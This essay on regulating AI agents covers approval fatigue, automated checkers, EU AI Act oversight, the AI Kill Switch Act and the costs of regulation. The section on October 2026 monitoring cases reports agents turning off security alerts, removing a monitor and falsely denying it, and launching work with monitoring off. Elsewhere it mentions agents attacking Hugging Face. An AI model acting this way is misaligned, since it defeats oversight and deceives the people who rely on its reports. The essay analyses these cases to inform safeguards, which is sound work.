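The overseer could still miss harm that builds up over several steps that each look harmless. Suppose an employer's hiring agent writes a summary of each application, including any health problems the applicant mentioned. It saves the summaries in a shared folder, then gives an outside recruiter access to the folder because he asked for the CVs. Each step looks reasonable, but together they disclose applicants' medical details to an outsider. By the time the agent asks to share the folder, the overseer may have forgotten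 what is in it.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. Overseers are usually also users who want the job finished, and repeated requests for approval cause "approval fatigue". They also get less practice at the work itself, so they are less prepared to step in when the agent fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Some of the evidence that AI erodes skills is preliminary or self-reported, but a large test has since measured approval fatigue directly.

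### Anthropic's test of human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human approval with an automated checker in Claude Code, an agent Anthropic sells that writes and runs software. In manual mode, the agent asks the user for permission before it runs commands, and users approved 97% of these requests. Most requests were probably safe, so this figure alone does not show that users were careless. But when the agent presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of these plans.

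For a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured. Partway through each session, the screen showed one clearly dangerous command, which could not run, in place of an ordinary request. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the checker stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

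| | Checker stopped the command | Checker allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone. The testers caught just 5% of the commands the checker missed, so they were a poor backup.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because users get more done when the agent interrupts them less. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. But an AI model graded the harm, and users who chose the checker may have differed from those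 who did not.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the checker did somewhat worse, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. The checker blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

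Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The test is good evidence against asking people to approve a long series of routine requests, but it doesn't show how the checker compares with an expert who carefully reviews a few important ones.

### Can a checker count as human oversight?

Many AI agents are not legally required to have human oversight. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the EU's AI Act covers agents, but its high-risk duties, which include human oversight, apply only to agents classed as high-risk. That usually includes hiring agents but not ordinary coding agents. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Its draft guidelines assess agentic systems as a whole, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, so a developer probably could not avoid these duties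 by splitting a hiring agent into small, harmless-looking parts.

Article 14 requires people to oversee AI systems but not to approve every action, so an automated checker with no person overseeing it would not satisfy the article. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who actually monitors a system may protect people better than one who approves each decision without examining it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight planned in advance is also compatible with Article 14.

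On this reading, people could use a checker as one of their oversight tools, as long as they set its rules, receive its alerts and can stop the agent. In Anthropic's test, the testers let 910 dangerous commands through and the checker let 116 through, so a law that required human approval and ruled out checkers could make such an agent less safe.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that Article 14 can work for agents. They argue that it assumes people can understand what a system is doing in real time and can halt or reverse it, which may be impossible when many agents work together at high speed. A checker reduces the number of actions a person has to examine, but the person still has to understand the ones it flags.

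Some laws require a person to make the decision, so an automated checker cannot satisfy them, however accurate it is. If an AI hiring agent rejects an applicant and a second AI system approves the rejection, the decision would still be "solely" automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, because no human took part. California likewise requires a doctor to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

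### The monitoring cases of October 2026

OpenAI also uses an automated monitor for its agents. According to OpenAI, it reviews the whole course of a session, not just single actions, and can pause the session and alert the user. This should help with harm that builds up over several steps. But OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns customers that the monitor can miss problems and that an action may be complete before it is flagged, and advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions.

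On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened this kind of monitoring during routine engineering work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent turned off alerts to OpenAI's security team. The other removed a monitor from a program and falsely told the user that it had not.

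*OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that no automatic safeguard stopped either agent. In the first case, the monitor kept recording problems, but no human received an alert. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The company suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish the task, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

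A regulator could act without first settling the agents' motives. Even a checker that stops 89% of dangerous commands stops none when it is off, so the law should accept a checker as a safeguard only if the agent cannot change it. Agents should also stop when their monitoring stops, much as a train brakes if the driver lets go of a safety handle. Zorz reports that OpenAI is moving in this direction, with plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of work and to shut down automatically any work that falls short. The second case also shows that an agent's own report is poor evidence that a safeguard is still running.

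### Alternatives to approving every step

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that Article 14 requires a graduated approach, in which the form of oversight depends on the particular action. It also finds that no existing system for controlling agents while they run fully does this. For the hiring agent, the rules might look like this:

| What the agent wants to do | Oversight |
|---|---|
| Read applications and draft emails | None at the time, but the system logs each action |
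| Invite applicants to interview | A recruiter reviews the day's invitations together before they go out |
| Reject an applicant | A recruiter decides each case |
| Read payroll records or change its own monitoring | Forbidden |

The last row covers limits on the agent's permissions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs the data a system can reach, from action control, which also governs what it may do. Such limits work even when nobody is watching. They should apply to totals as well as single actions, since an agent that may spend €99 without approval could do so 500 times.

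Users often loosen these limits themselves. Anthropic found that almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and that many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. An employer's duty to limit an agent's permissions would therefore have little effect if each employee could waive the limits to save time.

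Human consent is most valuable for acts that nobody can undo, such as paying a stranger, publishing private data or deleting the only copy of a file. If 20 of the agent's 2,000 daily actions are irreversible, a person could spend five minutes on each and finish in under two hours. Deciding which actions should need consent is difficult. Nobody can unsend an email, but requiring consent for every email would bring back approval fatigue. A regulator could name a few categories of action that need consent in each industry and require developers to justify how they treat the rest.

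Logs let people investigate what they did not see at the time, but only if they record the right details. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log can meet the wording of a recording duty and still fail to support oversight. An entry showing that the hiring agent shared a folder at 14:03 is little use unless it also shows what the folder contained, who asked for access and which rule allowed the agent to grant it. The agent should also not be able to edit the log.

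Someone has to be responsible for this oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act does not clearly require deployers to carry out the oversight measures that the developer specifies. A law could require each deployer to name a person who approves an agent's permissions, reads its incident reports and can switch it off. The law would also have to give that person the time and authority to do this, so that they don't become a scapegoat. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing an overseer who does not benefit from approving the agent's work. They also suggest testing overseers with planted errors, but acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse.

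### The AI Kill Switch Act

The last safeguard is a way to shut an agent down. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop their most powerful systems and cut off users' access. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in the U.S. House on 23 July, and it has not become law. By default, it would cover systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

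The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, so it could slow or restrict a system instead of shutting it down. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

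The Secretary could act only after an incident has occurred. Four kinds count:

- A system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Its unintended behaviour kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, for example by changing safety restrictions without permission.

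The bill is therefore narrower than its publicity suggests. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill itself gives no power to act on a danger before it leads to an incident. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would fill that gap.

The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) links the bill to the attack on Hugging Face, but that attack began in an OpenAI evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. The government might reply that an attack on an outside company is no longer structured testing. Congress could settle this by limiting the exclusion to tests that stay inside their intended environment.

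In other respects the bill may be too broad. Only the third kind of incident requires a minimum level of harm, so the October monitoring cases might have qualified even though nobody reported an injury. That breadth makes sense for the bill's duty to report incidents within 15 days. Whether it also makes sense for a shutdown power depends largely on how officials and judges interpret "proportionate".

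AI safety groups praised the bill, but Gardhouse and colleagues raise doubts about kill switches for agents in general. Someone must specify in advance what triggers an automatic switch, which is hard when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. Stopping an agent also does not reverse a payment it has made or recover data it has published. The bill partly avoids the need to specify triggers by letting an official decide, but an official may take days to learn of an incident that an agent causes in minutes.

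A shutdown could also harm people who rely on the system. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Roll Call reports that Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. A company can carry out a narrow order only if it has already built the means to do so. The bill would have the Secretary consider requiring gradual measures, such as slowing a system or moving its work to a backup, and weigh the risk to critical infrastructure. It provides for inspections after a shutdown order but does not expressly require companies to practise shutdowns before an emergency. Regular drills would test whether the switch works and whether a hospital that depends on the agent can keep treating patients without it.

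## What would mandatory rules cost, and who could misuse them?

Safety rules can themselves do harm. For example, a shutdown order could cut off an AI agent that a hospital relies on. Opponents argue that mandatory rules are expensive, protect large companies from smaller competitors, give politicians power they could abuse, fail to cover AI from abroad, and require knowledge that regulators don't have.

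### The price of complying

In a widely reported estimate, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, put the cost of the EU's AI Act at €31 billion over five years, with European businesses paying €10.9 billion a year by 2025. A firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. These figures leave out what Europe would lose if companies invested less in AI.

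The think tank CEPS, which had worked on the European Commission study behind these numbers, objected that the Center had misused them. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the study estimated compliance would add 17% to the cost of a high-risk system only if its developer did none of the required work already. CEPS assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. If those systems cost about as much as others, the Act would add at most 1.7% to total AI spending, and the €10.9 billion would fall to about €1.1 billion.

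But some firms would pay much more than the average. CEPS put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out of their assessment because most AI companies already had such a system. A start-up making its first CV-screening tool may well not have one.

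These forecasts concern the 2021 draft, and the real cost is still unknown because the main duties don't apply until December 2027. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) still repeats both the €400,000 and the 17%, and adds that high costs give companies a reason to look for ways around the Act. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, gives €320,000 to €600,000 for a firm with 50 workers, then up to €150,000 a year. Price lists are firmer evidence. BSI (2025), a British certification company, charges €2,390 a day to assess a quality management system, so ten days would cost €23,900. Most of the expense is therefore probably the firm's own preparation.

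Whether such sums are too high depends on how many people the product affects. If compliance costs €300,000 and employers use the CV tool on 500,000 applicants, that is 60 cents per applicant. For a tool that screens 2,000 applicants, the same cost would be €150 per applicant, and the developer might never build the tool.

Users also lose out when a company withholds a product from a regulated market. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) gives the example of Meta, which withheld an advanced model from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. Meta was also complaining about data protection law, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of the AI Act alone. Postponing rules has drawbacks too. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accepted that delaying the high-risk duties could delay their benefits for fundamental rights.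 Commission staff considered the delay proportionate because applying the duties on time might have been impossible or extremely expensive.

### What slow drug approval cost patients

Drug regulation offers decades of evidence on delay. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a harmful drug they approved can be identified and can hire lawyers, while nobody blames the regulator when patients die of their disease waiting for a good drug.

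A 1962 American law required companies to prove their drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and hurt consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on drugs. The law probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since the number of new drugs per dollar of research also fell in Britain, though by less, and the rules there were looser.

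A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, which sped up approvals. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while patients lost at most 56,000 years to drugs that the agency later withdrew as unsafe.

Approval has also prevented great harm. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States largely escaped because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of safety and the company never got approval. Congress passed the 1962 law after this near miss.

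Together, these findings favour fast, well-staffed review over no review. Deadlines are a poor substitute for staff. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

The same trade-off applies to the triage tool. Suppose it would save 40 lives a year if it works but would kill 100 people before anyone noticed if it is faulty. A six-month review that catches every fault would prevent those 100 deaths if the tool is faulty, but the delay would lead to 20 deaths if it works. If the chance of a fault is 10%, the review leads to 18 deaths on average and prevents 10. At 20%, it leads to 16 and prevents 20. The review saves lives on balance if the chance of a fault is above one in six, or above about 3% if the review takes only one month. Speed matters even more for frontier models, because a newer model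 may replace the one under review before six months are up.

### Do rules protect large companies from small ones?

A €400,000 compliance cost is 4% of turnover for a firm with a turnover of €10 million and 0.004% for one with €10 billion. Small firms also have fewer lawyers to interpret the law. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* therefore calls licensing a "regulatory moat" for established companies.

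Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, gives some evidence for this. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that soon after the law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the supplier market became about 17% more concentrated. Google and Facebook gained market share. Websites apparently kept the suppliers they thought safest to deal with, which were often the biggest.

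Size thresholds avoid much of this problem for frontier models. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act applied its main reporting duties only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Cato Institute. A $400,000 cost would be less than 0.1% of that revenue. But thresholds can discourage growth. In France, where several labour duties begin at 50 employees, unusually many firms stop at 49.

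Company size is a worse basis for exempting ordinary products, because a CV tool that discriminates does the same harm to an applicant whether ten people built it or ten thousand. Reducing the cost of compliance for small firms makes more sense than exempting them. The Commission's Omnibus proposal let small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system, which only the very smallest could do before (Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*). The proposal also extended some relief to companies with up to 750 staff and €150 million in turnover, according to Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*. Authorities could go further by publishing template documents and free test data, which would spread a fixed cost across the industry.

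Rules can also help small firms. A hospital choosing a triage tool may know the large software companies but not a start-up, and it can't easily test their products. A certificate it trusts would let the start-up compete on safety. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites scholars who argue that the AI Act could increase public trust and give companies enough legal clarity to innovate with confidence. That benefit depends on finished standards, which the Act still mostly lacks.

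### Approval as a political weapon

An official who can block the release of an AI model can demand something in return for allowing it. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that the government would probably use such a power to punish companies it dislikes. He thinks the risk is especially high for AI because people use it to express themselves. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials might start with conditions that serve the public and later restrict what models can output.

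American courts are hostile to "prior restraint", requiring government permission to publish. Courts haven't settled how far this protects the release of an AI model. A law under which officials check only whether a model helps people build weapons should be easier to defend than one that lets them judge its political answers.

A dispute in 2026 tested these fears. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The government then labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. In August, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that these actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memo that officials wrote after taking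 two of the three measures it was meant to support.

In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

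Those cases were about military contracts. The order of 12 June, which barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, was much closer to a safety veto. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

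David Sacks, a supporter of the government, gave a different account. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he described the jailbreak as serious enough to enable a cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein thinks export law gave the order a plausible basis, but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. It lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

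This evidence doesn't show whether the order was retaliation or a clumsy response to a real danger. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, notes that the government did not announce the decision itself, developers could not have foreseen it, and similar models did not get similar treatment.

Still, the episode is a weak argument against safety legislation, because the government did all this without an approval law, and its testing programme was officially voluntary. Londoño opposes an FDA for AI but concludes that the informal version may be worse, since a formal process would at least have to give technical reasons and allow appeals. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, also wants Congress to replace what it calls de facto licensing with clear procedures. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic's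 Latest AI Model* says the government needs to be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but with protection against favouritism.

A law could provide some of that protection by limiting the official's discretion. It could list the only dangers that justify an order, and require the official to give written reasons and treat models with the same test results alike. Secret criteria make this difficult. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, notes that the June testing programme relies on a classified benchmark, so a judge might have to examine the results in private.

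Court review also has to be quick. The district court took six months to strike down the Pentagon's measures, while the export order lasted only 18 days. A law could make an emergency order lapse after, for example, two weeks unless a judge finds that the evidence supports it. Outside evaluators could also help, because an official who cited a danger that no evaluator had found would have to explain the discrepancy. The Cato Institute sees this as an advantage of the licensed auditors in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, although the government would decide who gets a licence.

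Premarket approval is easier to misuse than a power to suspend models. An official has to issue an order to suspend a model, and the company can challenge it, whereas under an approval law an official can block a release by never deciding on the application. Congress could make approval automatic after 60 days without a decision, but then an overworked agency might let a dangerous model through.

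### Foreign developers and free models

A national rule may leave much of the danger unregulated. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, wrote after the June order that many Chinese systems had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and would probably match its abilities within months. Reason's *The CHAT Act Won't Protect Kids, But it Might Break the Internet* (2025) predicts that compulsory identity checks for chatbots would drive young Americans to unsafe overseas services.

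Product law has long dealt with foreign makers by controlling what they sell. The AI Act likewise applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market. A Chinese company selling a CV-screening tool there must appoint a representative in the EU who keeps its documents available to the authorities. The importer must check that the company has assessed the tool, and an employer that uses it has its own duties as a deployer. A German start-up that builds such a tool on a free Chinese model becomes the tool's developer and must meet the same requirements.

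These rules work because regulators can find an employer and penalize it. They won't stop a criminal who downloads a model and runs it on a private computer. One country also can't vet the models that foreign developers publish.

International agreement could reach further, at least for new frontier models, because their training runs are hard to hide. Countries could agree on common tests and let inspectors verify them. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes using trade to secure such a deal. Chatham House considers global governance impossible without the United States and its AI companies, and thinks sudden US policy changes have made cooperation harder. An agreement would also do nothing about models that people have already copied.

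Leakage weakens a rule but doesn't make it useless. If free models will catch up with a dangerous model in six months, restricting that model delays wide access to its capabilities by six months. Anthropic used such a delay when it first gave Mythos only to selected organisations, so they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. The June order suited this purpose badly because it also shut out foreign defenders. A national rule also still covers accidents at home, such as OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face.

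Opponents also fear that safety reviews would let China overtake the United States. A review before release need not slow research, since a developer can work on its next model while it waits. But letting that work continue also limits the protection, because many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally, as Helen Toner of Georgetown University points out in comments posted by Encode. Barriers to release would leave those risks in place and make outside experts wait longer to examine the models.

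### Regulators who know too little

Tests for the worst dangers are immature, and the authorities have too few staff to run them. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that member states are expected to encourage innovation, explain the Act, supervise companies and enforce the law all at once. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, no outside assessment body had been formally designated under the Act by early 2026.

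A poorly informed rule can create new dangers. An opinion article in CyberScoop opposes the AI Kill Switch Act, arguing that a compulsory shutdown mechanism would give attackers a new target. It compares the bill with the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that the US government designed so that investigators could read messages. In 1994 a researcher showed how users could defeat that feature. The article objects to this one safeguard rather than to regulation in general, and it supports compulsory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability.

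The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would give CAISI, the federal testing centre, $100 million a year. Money can solve only part of the problem, because some of the tests that staff would need to run haven't been invented.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Given this uncertainty, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should prepare society to withstand misuse and accidents instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. As training gets cheaper, more people can build capable models, so restrictions become harder to enforce. Restrictions may also make society more fragile, because everybody depends on the safeguards of a few companies.

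Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model often has too little context to identify a harmful request. A marketer and a fraudster might ask for a persuasive email in identical words. An email filter that detects the same message going to 10,000 strangers, or a bank that detects an unusual payment, has much better evidence, so they would put many defences in systems like these. They also support incident reporting, transparency and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help regulators learn.

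The essay's approach suits harms that people can notice, contain and repair, such as a stolen payment that a bank may be able to refund. It suits an epidemic less well, because nobody can undo one and a vaccine might arrive months too late. The essay also appeared more than a year before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. If agents can find weaknesses faster than hospitals and small businesses can repair them, those organisations may need the time a restricted release gives them.

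It is also unclear who should pay for resilience. A hospital that strengthens its network against AI-assisted attacks pays to reduce a danger that someone else's product made worse. Unless governments or developers share that cost, many organisations will do too little to protect themselves.

### Objections to some rules and to all of them

Every rule costs something, even a duty to report incidents, and every national rule misses some foreign activity. Because these two objections apply to all regulation, they don't justify rejecting a rule without comparing the size of its costs and gaps with the harm it prevents. A duty that costs little and covers most of the market can still be worthwhile.

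The other three depend much more on how the rules are designed. Small firms suffer most from duties with a high fixed cost. Political misuse is a serious danger when an official can withhold permission or suspend a model, but a duty to keep logs gives officials little leverage. Weak knowledge of the risks is an argument for rules that collect evidence and against rules that require judging how dangerous a model is.

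All five objections apply to premarket approval for frontier models, and the remedies conflict. Regulators who don't yet know which tests matter need the freedom to change their criteria, but that freedom also makes retaliation easy. Exempting small developers protects competition but could let a dangerous one avoid review. A legislature that wants to require approval has to choose which of these risks to accept.
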